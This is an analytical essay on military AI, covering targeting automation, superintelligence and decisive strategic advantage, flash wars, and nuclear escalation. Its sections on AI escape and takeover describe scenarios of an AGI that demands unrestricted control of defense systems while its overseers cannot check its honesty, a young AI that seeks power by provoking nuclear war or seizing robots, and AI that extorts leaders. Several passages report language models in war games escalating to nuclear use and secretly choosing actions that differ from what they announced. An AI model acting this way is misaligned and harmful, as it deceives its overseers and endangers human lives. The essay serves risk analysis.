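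People also reject correct information under stress. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defenses, also examines the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

However, a machine without anger can still carry out a policy that people set in anger. People decided how low to set Lavender's threshold and how many civilian deaths to accept for each target. A soldier may also refuse an order to kill prisoners, but a weapon will carry it out unless its makers have designed it not to.

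Greater precision would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong person, it makes 100 mistakes. If automation cuts the error rate to 2 percent but lets the army carry out 10,000 strikes, it makes 200.

Good evidence for automation would come from comparing similar attacks with and without human approval. Independent investigators would have to count the civilians harmed and the legitimate targets missed, including where the enemy was trying to fool the sensors. No army has published such a comparison for attacks on people, and armies that do not investigate their strikes cannot produce one.

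The case for automated missile defense is much stronger. Hawley supports near-autonomous firing against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. Even Sharkey, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, treats defenses such as the Phalanx separately because they protect a small area, do not target people, and operate only when someone switches them on in an emergency. These arguments hardly apply to killing a chosen person in an apartment, because the attacker rarely has only seconds to stop an incoming weapon.

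The humanitarian argument is more convincing for software that can cancel an attack but cannot start one. Such a program could have compared the American list of targets in Iran with public maps and websites, and might have flagged the school in Minab. Its mistakes would stop the army from attacking some legitimate targets, but they would not directly kill anyone.

### When the adviser is far more capable

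Suppose that 99 percent of a targeting system's proposals are correct and that a human reviewer judges 90 percent of cases correctly. Suppose also that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's, and that the reviewer blocks every proposal that seems wrong. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer blocks 90 of them. The reviewer also blocks 990 of the 9,900 correct proposals.

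The reviewer therefore blocks 11 legitimate targets for every mistake prevented. That may well be worth it, since killing an innocent person can be far worse than missing a target. But if the system is right 99.99 percent of the time, the reviewer blocks about 1,000 legitimate targets and has a 90 percent chance of stopping the only mistake. A commander who wants to win will be tempted to tell the reviewer to stop objecting.

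The calculation overestimates the reviewer. Someone who sees only what the system has selected lacks the evidence to judge independently and will tend to share its mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* found that, in tests of teams of people and AI, experts often struggled to recognize AI mistakes and recover from them. People who use an opaque system can also act against their own considered values while believing that they are following them, according to Karlan (2024), whose work MINT Lab reviews.

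People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. An officer who could never have located a hidden launcher can still recognize it in a photograph, provided the photograph is genuine. A second AI system from another supplier could look for errors in the first one's proposals, though the officer would then have to trust that system, and both might miss the same errors. These checks work best for individual facts and are much less useful for a prediction that killing a certain general will end the war sooner, because the officer would have to understand the whole plan to judge it.

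Human approval could still be meaningful for higher-level decisions. Political leaders can decide whom the country is fighting, how many civilian deaths they will accept, and when the system must stop, even if the machine is better at matching weapons to targets. But they would probably rely on the same machine for information about the war's progress and the number of civilian deaths, so they would need another source for that information.

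## What superintelligence would add

A targeting system can outperform its human reviewers and still be ordinary software that can only match weapons to targets. A superintelligence could also plan the war, mislead the enemy and design new weapons. One way to judge how much that would add is to keep the weapons the same and change only who or what directs them.

Suppose a country has one network that links 2,000 cruise missiles, a million autonomous drones, the satellites and radars that guide them, and a stock of cyberweapons. A hostile navy blockades one of the country's islands, and the government orders the network's director to end the blockade. The director could be a human staff, ordinary software with fixed instructions, or a superintelligence.

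| | Human staff | Ordinary software | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Compares a few plans over several days | Finds the best plan in minutes, by measures that people chose | Also looks for plans that nobody thought to include |
| Coordination | Can direct only a small part of the drones at once | Directs all the drones at once | About the same |
| Deception | Uses decoys and false radio traffic | Repeats tricks that people programmed | Invents a different false story for each enemy commander |
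| Weapons research | Needs years for a new design | Speeds up the calculations | Might produce many designs in weeks |
| Production | Depends on existing factories | Wastes less time and material | Might design much better factories, which someone must build |

Superintelligence would add least to coordination. Ordinary software can already assign each of 100 drones a different target, and if each drone can destroy only one target, better coordination cannot raise the total above 100.

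Planning leaves more room for improvement. Programs beat every human at chess and Go, which have fixed rules, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that commanders have won many wars by breaking what everyone assumed were the rules. A superintelligence might notice that a blockade depends on two fuel tankers, or that the enemy would withdraw in exchange for fishing rights.

However, intelligence cannot fully make up for missing information. The political scientist James Fearon gives an example in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If a general tosses coins in a private room to choose a route of attack, no AI can know the route before the order goes out. With four equally likely routes, even the best planner has only a one-in-four chance of guessing right.

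A superintelligence directing the system would probably differ most from human directors in its ability to deceive, which requires data and computing power but no new factories. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kobi Hackenburg and others that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. Getting an admiral to betray a fleet would be much harder than winning an argument. But Fearon, who is skeptical of most claims about superintelligence, admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

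On its first day in charge, a superintelligence would have the same missiles and drones as the human staff but would use them more cleverly. It might design new weapons within weeks, but building and testing them would take longer, so how much it adds depends heavily on how much time it has.

### Five functions of a military AI

Turchin and Denkenberger expect an advanced military AI to have five functions. They argue that each could fail with global consequences even if the system never improved itself.

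- *Strategy.* The system might advise its government to strike first or lose forever. Ordinary software that people told to end the blockade might recommend bombing the enemy's home ports, because nobody had told it how much the government feared a wider war.
- *Control of all units.* A wrong command could spread through the whole force. In a human staff, an absurd order passes through several officers who might question it.
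- *Nuclear deterrence.* This function combines early warning with a "dead hand" for automatic retaliation. The warning system could raise a false alarm, and people would find it hard to recognize an AI's mistake in time.
- *Weapons manufacture.* The system might succeed too well. The nuclear program of the 1940s led to thermonuclear bombs, which were far more powerful than the weapons its founders had planned, and to the idea of a cobalt bomb, which would spread long-lasting fallout.
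- *Cyber weapons.* The victim might treat an attack as an act of war. An attack could also rewrite the goals of the other side's military AI, with results that neither side wanted.

A more intelligent director would make some of these failures less likely. It would probably catch more absurd orders and false alarms than ordinary software does, as long as its sensors were working and nobody had tampered with the data. But it would worsen the problem with weapons manufacture, which comes from the system's ability.

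If one superintelligence runs all five functions, a fault in its aims affects all of them at once, whereas a fault in a separate strategy program wouldn't affect the early-warning program. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which an American AGI asks for unrestricted access to every defense system, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese AGI from attacking. American leaders agree. By then they depend on the system for information about the threat, so they would have little means of checking whether it was telling the truth.

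### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea of a decisive strategic advantage well known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives the definition as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination," where "it" is whoever holds the advantage. The argument that a superintelligence would provide one has three premises:

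1. AI becomes able to do AI research and improves itself so quickly that the first project leaves all others far behind.
2. The leader converts that intelligence into weapons and production that no rival can match.
3. The rivals can neither catch up nor protect themselves in the meantime.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known military version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares the military effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

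Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match or exceed the coalition's lead over Iraq. He also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. This is a much stronger claim, because three months would equal 25 years of ordinary progress only if a century of progress fit into a single year.

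### How fast AI could improve itself

The first premise has gained support since Bostrom wrote. Rendall and colleagues suggested in October 2026 that AI research may already be in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI agents now play a crucial role in engineering new AI. They cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that, once AI outperforms humans at most tasks, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

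Forecasts in the RAND collection differ widely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. The progress of 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better, but it is little evidence of how long that absorption would take.

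According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. If thinking takes 90 percent of the time needed for a discovery and experiments take the rest, even infinitely fast thinking makes discovery only ten times faster. That would still fit a century of discovery into a decade, so Kelly's objection does little to weaken the slower version of Aschenbrenner's argument, but it seriously weakens the version in which a few months are enough. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI would have to test each new version of itself, and would face the same difficulty in controlling its successor that humans face in controlling it.

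The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. In 2014 this was a very strong objection. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) gave the example of a project with a billion-dollar budget, which would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that even a gain of that size would give the project only a modest share of world output.

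AI projects have become much larger since then. The four biggest American technology companies planned to invest an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, so one of them would need only about a 60-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano's main point still holds, though. He thought very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but saw little reason to expect one from slower change.

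Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed about slower change, giving at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments and revised it, so that estimate deserves little weight.

### From ideas to weapons

According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a superintelligence could gain a military advantage by providing a "wonder weapon" that disables the enemy's command and control, or by greatly speeding up science and industry, which would be a much slower route.

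In Fearon's example, an AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Engineers still have to set up factories and settle many details, and officers then have to decide how to organize, train and supply the units that will use the swarm. These people disagree about costs and priorities, which a better design doesn't change, and many of them keep information to themselves.

The Pentagon's Replicator program supports Fearon, since it promised thousands of machines and delivered hundreds. But Ukraine, under the pressure of war, went from pledging a million drones a year to making about ten million. Procurement slows production, though a government that is frightened enough can remove many of the obstacles.

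Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove more of them by building further robot factories. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two countries start with equal economies and only one grows, at 30 percent a year, its output will be 30 percent larger than the other's after one year and almost 14 times as large after ten. The advantage would eventually be overwhelming, but the weaker country would have years of warning.

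Digital weapons are the main exception, because they need no new factories and software can copy itself. In the blockade example, the superintelligence could attack the ships' navigation and fuel systems on the first day. It could not be sure of success, because it would have to find a way into each ship, and ships of different ages and makers have different weaknesses.

### Whether rivals could catch up

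A lead is useful only while it lasts. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI. If all of them succeeded at evenly spaced times over two years, the second would succeed about seven days after the first. But the even spacing is arbitrary, and far fewer than 100 teams can now afford to compete at the frontier, so the real gap would probably be longer than a week.

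The lead might still be short, since open-weight models were less than a year behind the best models at cyber tasks in 2025. Theft could close the gap faster, and Aschenbrenner thinks it is trivially easy for China to infiltrate American AI companies. By his account, the third premise fails unless the companies greatly improve their security.

An AI might also recruit allies before its rivals caught up. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion compared a superintelligence to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could get local help too, for example by advising one side in a war between humans.

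### Submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have in 1991, are the most serious problem for the third premise. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon doubts all of this. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. An enemy could also use decoys to make the search harder. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining all the sensor data may be too much for any computer, however advanced.

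A hypothetical example shows how demanding the task would be. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and a superintelligence has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, it has about a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110. If the chance for each were 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all would be about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation.

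If submarines in the ocean became too easy to find, a country could keep them in a large lake that enemy ships can't reach, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, which Fearon mentions. If it feared that its enemy would build a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory instead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive and not connected to any network, and that physics limits how far useful sound travels through the sea. They also warn that some countermeasures would be extremely dangerous, such as giving more people the authority to launch or building more dead-hand systems.

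An attacker would use both a disarming strike and a missile shield, which Fearon's case does not account for. He discusses them separately and says that one or the other would have to be nearly perfect. If one submarine with 64 warheads survived the strike and the shield stopped 90 percent of them, about six would get through. The prospect of losing six cities would still deter almost any human government, but it might not deter a superintelligence that did not care about cities.

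Moving submarines into lakes could take years, and a rival that did not know about the superintelligence would not start. But the attacker would also need time to build and deliver its millions of tiny drones, and a worried government can send more submarines to sea or scatter its mobile launchers fairly quickly. This supports Fearon's argument when the target is a large nuclear power that is paying attention. A country with a small arsenal and few submarines would be much more vulnerable.

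In a more general reply to him, Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball," after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If an AI may have any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect against it. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but it is no reason to believe that any particular way of defeating deterrence would work.

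Even a superintelligence that could not disarm a nuclear rival might change the balance of power. Goldstein and Salib expect its owner to win proxy wars, in which neither nuclear power's survival is at stake. If the navy in the blockade example belonged to a nuclear power, the superintelligence could probably sink the ships and free the island, because few governments would risk their capital city over the island, but it could not safely invade the enemy's homeland.

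That result would fall short of world domination, but a government might find it almost as frightening. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a country is "near-totally disempowered" if its ruling party falls or the country is no longer a great power. A superintelligence could end a rival's great-power status without destroying any of its nuclear warheads.

### Whether a superintelligence would need existing weapons

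The scenario so far gives the superintelligence a million drones. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have suggested that it would not need them. According to Turchin, they think a superintelligence could create its own weapons by working out how proteins fold. Turchin and Denkenberger mention one possible weapon, clouds of microscopic machines that would disarm nuclear weapons. If a superintelligence could make its own weapons, keeping missiles and drones off a common network would not protect anyone.

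AI has become much better at predicting how proteins fold, but this has not led to an army of microscopic machines. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because designing a machine out of proteins is far harder than predicting a protein's shape. But it fits Fearon's point that an answer on a computer is not yet a weapon, since someone would still have to make the first machines in a laboratory.

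Roman Yampolskiy also thinks an AI would avoid building an ordinary army, but his reason is that people would notice. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, he expects an AI to make small, sophisticated weapons, perhaps biological ones, or to seize existing nuclear weapons. The second option makes existing arsenals important again, even for a very capable AI.

### Mass killing without superintelligence

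Turchin argues that a large robot army could kill enormous numbers of people without a superintelligence. He illustrates how simple the instructions could be with a program of a few lines: find a human, kill the human, repeat. The robots would already handle the difficult work of moving, seeing and aiming. A command error or a fairly simple virus might be enough to start the program.

The program is simple partly because it does not choose between people, which avoids the base-rate problem. The software only has to distinguish people from objects such as trees.

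Turchin's argument depends on an army that is already armed, charged and close to its victims. If a quarter of the million drones in the blockade example each killed one person, about 250,000 people would die, nearly all within range of where the drones started. That would be one of the worst massacres in history, but not a global catastrophe as defined here.

A simple program would also keep using the same method while people learned to jam the drones, shelter from them or destroy their charging stations, whereas a superintelligence would change its plan. Ordinary software is therefore enough to massacre unprepared people, but defeating an organized defense would take considerably more intelligence.

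### When ready-made weapons matter most

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI so capable that it can invent its own weapons, and Turchin's concerns weapons so numerous that almost any software could kill with them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an intermediate case, a "young AI" that is somewhat more capable than humans and short of time. Its owners might switch it off, and another project might produce a rival within days or weeks. If it sought power, it would not have time for a long search for an elegant method, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to prefer crude ones that need less planning, such as provoking a nuclear war or taking over existing robots.

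| Director of the network | What it could do without the network | What the network would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Almost nothing | The ability to kill, but with little ability to adapt |
| AI somewhat above human level, with a few weeks | Hacking, persuasion and planning | Physical force that it has no time to build |
| The same AI, with several years | Get people or robots to build weapons for it | A faster start |
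| A superintelligence with several years | Perhaps invent weapons that nobody has thought of | Possibly very little |

The young AI gains the most from the network because it is clever enough to use the weapons well but has no time to replace them. A government that owned such an AI and feared losing its lead would be in the same position. In Aschenbrenner's account, a lead of months could be decisive because of superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of small drones that threaten every enemy leader and official and their families. The swarms would need many of the same parts as a global automated targeting system, and most of those parts would have to come from existing stocks if the swarms were built within a few months.

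Nobody knows how long AI would remain in this range. It might go from human level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, though it could do a great deal of damage in that time. Uneven progress would make this period longer. AI can already break into a well-built office network without human help, yet it still relies on people to build and run most factories. An AI could become superhuman at hacking and strategy years before it could produce its own missiles, and during those years it would depend on weapons that people had built and left ready to fire.

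## Accidental war between automated systems

Weapons that people have left ready to fire could also start a war that nobody wants. In a flash war, automated systems on two sides attack and retaliate so quickly that the fighting escalates before humans can intervene. Paul Scharre and others who warn of this compare it to the 2010 stock-market flash crash.

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or 9 percent. More than half of the drop came in about five minutes, and the index regained most of that loss within half an hour. American regulators traced the crash partly to an investment company's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that follow the price of shares. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts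 and rapidly passed them back and forth to each other. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Each program was following its own rule correctly, though experts still argue about how much this one sale mattered.

Rival military systems could interact just as badly. Their designers work separately and in secret, so nobody can test one country's software against another's before a crisis.

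The crash ended after the futures exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The stock exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a war, no equivalent body can halt both sides at once or undo a missile strike. Low prices also attract buyers, which slows a crash, whereas sinking a ship gives its owner a reason to retaliate.

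In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs act in thousandths of a second, but an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a long-range drone takes hours. Only cyberweapons, jammers, air defenses and forces already close to one another could fight nearly as fast as programs trade. No known war has started because automated systems reacted to one another. The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is little help in estimating how likely this is to happen between armies.

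### Speed and the response rule

Suppose two fleets of armed drones face each other in a disputed strait. One drone fires by mistake, and each fleet then answers the other's last attack. A reply comes every ten seconds, for a total of 60 in ten minutes. The first attack counts as 1 in the table, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Strength of each reply | Last reply after ten minutes | All attacks added together |
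|---|---|---|
| 10% stronger than the attack it answers | About 300 | About 3,300 |
| Equal | 1 | 61 |
| 10% weaker | About 0.002 | About 10 |
| One side 10% stronger, the other 10% weaker | About 0.7 | About 55 |

If each reply is 10 percent stronger than the last, the violence grows about 300-fold in ten minutes. If each is 10 percent weaker, the violence dies out. With only one reply an hour, the escalating exchange would take two and a half days to reach the same level, and two presidents could talk on the phone long before then. People therefore need to stop the exchange only if the response rule makes it escalate, and the speed of the replies determines whether they have time.

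A country can make a flash war less likely without its enemy's agreement, because in the last row one side's weaker replies slightly more than cancel out the other's stronger ones. Its generals may object that weak replies invite further attacks. A compromise would be to let the fleet reply freely for one minute and then hold fire until a person decides what to do. Even under the stronger rule, the attacks would have grown by only 77 percent by the end of that minute.

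A retaliation rule needs some margin for error to be safe, even if it aims only to match each attack. If each fleet's software overestimates the attacks on it by 10 percent and tries to match them, the result is the same as in the first row, although both sides believe they are responding equally.

Real fighting would not escalate this smoothly, partly because weapons run out. If the first attack were a single cruise missile, the top row would require 3,300 of them, more than most countries own. A flash war might therefore stop within minutes, but both governments, which might be nuclear-armed, would then have to explain their losses to an angry public.

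### A false alarm in 1983

A false alarm could also start a war. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were unusually tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

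Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack regardless of what he reported, so nobody can know whether he prevented a nuclear war. But he doubted the alarm mainly because of what he believed about American strategy, which the warning system did not take into account. A modern system could do so, and could also check the radars and the angle of the sun within seconds.

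Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. About 99 percent of its alarms will be false. If leaders in a crisis believe that the chance of an attack is one in 100 a day, the same alarm will seem about 91 percent likely to be real, even though the sensors have not changed. Software that takes the political situation into account would make the same adjustment, so a false alarm is most dangerous when relations are already bad.

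### The "dead hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union also introduced Perimeter, often called the "dead hand," which leaders could switch on during a crisis. According to Maas and colleagues, it would then launch the Soviet nuclear arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained part of the system.

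Leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether an alarm like Petrov's was real, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But a nuclear accident during a communications failure could have resembled an attack that had killed the leadership, and the crew would then have been the last safeguard.

Some American defense commentators have called for an AI-supported version, though Maas and colleagues report that senior US defense officials rule it out. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal more to weaker countries that are losing power, since they have the most reason to fear that an enemy could destroy their leadership and weapons in a single attack.

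### One order to every weapon

In August 2012 the trading company Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the company's eight servers, and old code on that server sent millions of orders that nobody intended. An army that controls all its drones through one program could make the same kind of mistake.

Suppose that each of 1,000 drones has a separate 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis. About ten will attack, and the enemy may accept that they malfunctioned. Now suppose that a single program controls all 1,000 and has a 1 percent chance during a crisis of a fault that makes them all attack together. The average number of mistaken attacks per crisis is ten in both cases, but the enemy would almost certainly take an attack by all 1,000 drones for a deliberate offensive.

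According to Maas and colleagues, Turchin and Denkenberger also warn of such command errors but think the errors are more likely to cause broad instability than a global catastrophe.

### Misread signals and the fear of a first strike

Governments often move forces to send a message, which the other side has to interpret. Automation makes interpretation harder. If a patrol drone loses its satellite signal and drifts over a border, the government that owns it will call this an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate test of the other side's defenses. Software may also miss what people understand intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, who argues that an AI built to expect purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided.

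A misread signal is more dangerous when a country fears losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike. Suppose it has 100 missiles and expects only ten to survive a surprise attack. When an alarm sounds, its leaders must choose between launching on uncertain evidence and possibly losing 90 missiles. AI could add to this fear if drones start following submarines or waiting near missile bases, even if the country operating them only wants to watch. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear doesn't have to be justified to make leaders quick to launch. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may each think they are stronger and expect to win.

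### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues consider nuclear escalation a much more plausible route from military AI to global catastrophe than drone swarms. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The chapter describes six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. *AI makes nuclear decisions.* A government lets software authorize a launch, or lets it draw up targets after a launch order without a person checking them.
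2. *People have less time.* AI speeds up the fighting, so leaders decide in a hurry. This can happen even if the enemy's AI is much less capable than they believe.
3. *AI fails somewhere nearby.* The fault is in a power grid, an intelligence computer or a vehicle that carries warheads, and it affects the nuclear forces that depend on it.
4. *AI corrupts the information.* Fake videos or reports mislead leaders about what is happening.
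5. *AI helps hackers.* They break into nuclear command systems, or into other systems that the victim associates with nuclear weapons.
6. *AI upsets the balance of power.* One country seems to be gaining the ability to destroy another's nuclear weapons, or both adopt unsafe technology because they are racing.

Some of these routes could lead to a deliberate attack, for instance if a government believed it could disarm its rival. Others lead to war through false information or human and machine failures. In "catalytic" escalation, a third party provokes the war, for example by faking evidence that one nuclear power is about to attack another.

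Only the first route requires a government to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, and Maas and colleagues found few governments seriously interested in doing so. The other five could occur while a president still made every nuclear decision.

### War games with language models

Language models may influence such decisions by summarizing intelligence or suggesting options, so researchers have tested how they behave in simulated crises. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models, now several generations old, run eight invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that experiment escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

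In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players acted as leaders of nuclear powers. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

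At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was cautious and won none of its games against other models when there was no time limit, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them.

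The games also included accidents. The computer occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintentional. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. One of those actions was a series of tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited to military targets."

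These results depend as much on the design of the games as on the models. The accidents could only make things worse, and they affected 86 percent of the games. Losing a simulated city has no real consequences for a model, which may treat the exercise as a game to win. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. He also notes that the games with deadlines had different stories from those without, so the deadline may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

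Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on a much larger scale but with simpler questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but they recommended threatening nuclear force much more often. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear force made up 8 to 23 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

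The 2 percent figure is for single decisions, while Payne's 95 percent is for whole games. An average game had almost 16 turns and two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The deadlines and accidents in Payne's games, and the models' tendency to answer escalation with escalation, could explain much of the gap between 47 and 95 percent. A real crisis that involved many decisions could carry a high risk of nuclear use even if the rate per decision were low.

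The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

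Language and wording can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked for a decision in the tenth, changing only the language. Although the rules made a nuclear launch the winning move every time, Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In a non-nuclear game about a dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that reminding models of norms strongly reduced escalation.

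None of these tests shows what an officer would do with a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their models had to choose from a fixed list without asking for more information. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. The best models of late 2026 are more capable than any in these tests, but not necessarily more restrained. The most useful finding is that the models were inconsistent, so a staff that consults a model once cannot tell whether it would give the opposite advice a minute later.

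### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also prevent some accidental wars. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) credits AI with improving strategic warning, but also warns of new vulnerabilities and unintended escalation. If staff take ten minutes to assess an alarm and software takes one, a president gains nine minutes to think. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that cause miscalculation.

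The benefit of faster analysis depends on how armies use the time it saves. If both sides use it to respond sooner, the president gains no extra time to decide. A system that detects incoming missiles more reliably is good for both sides because it makes a mistaken retaliation less likely, but one that finds the other side's hidden launchers more reliably gives that side a reason to fire early.

Better analysis can also make leaders too confident. Petrov was useful partly because he distrusted his equipment, but AI could make such distrust less likely. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in 2025 that using AI to combine many sources into one picture "may create false confidence," according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

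### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in how much they cover.

| Country | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop both for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and for carrying them out (reaffirmed in May 2026) |
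| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions (joint paper with the United States, 2022) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (joint statement with the United States, 2024) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role (2026) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) |
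| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |
| Israel and North Korea | No pledge |

The American, British and French wording is the broadest because it covers the information leaders receive, while the Chinese and Indian statements cover only decisions. But it does not specify how much a person has to do. An analyst who glances at an AI summary before sending it to the president is involved in informing the decision, but may add no more scrutiny than the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

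The governments have not agreed on definitions, and the Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. Checking a rival's compliance would be hard, because the satellite images used to count missile silos cannot show what software does. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned about it only after the Soviet collapse.

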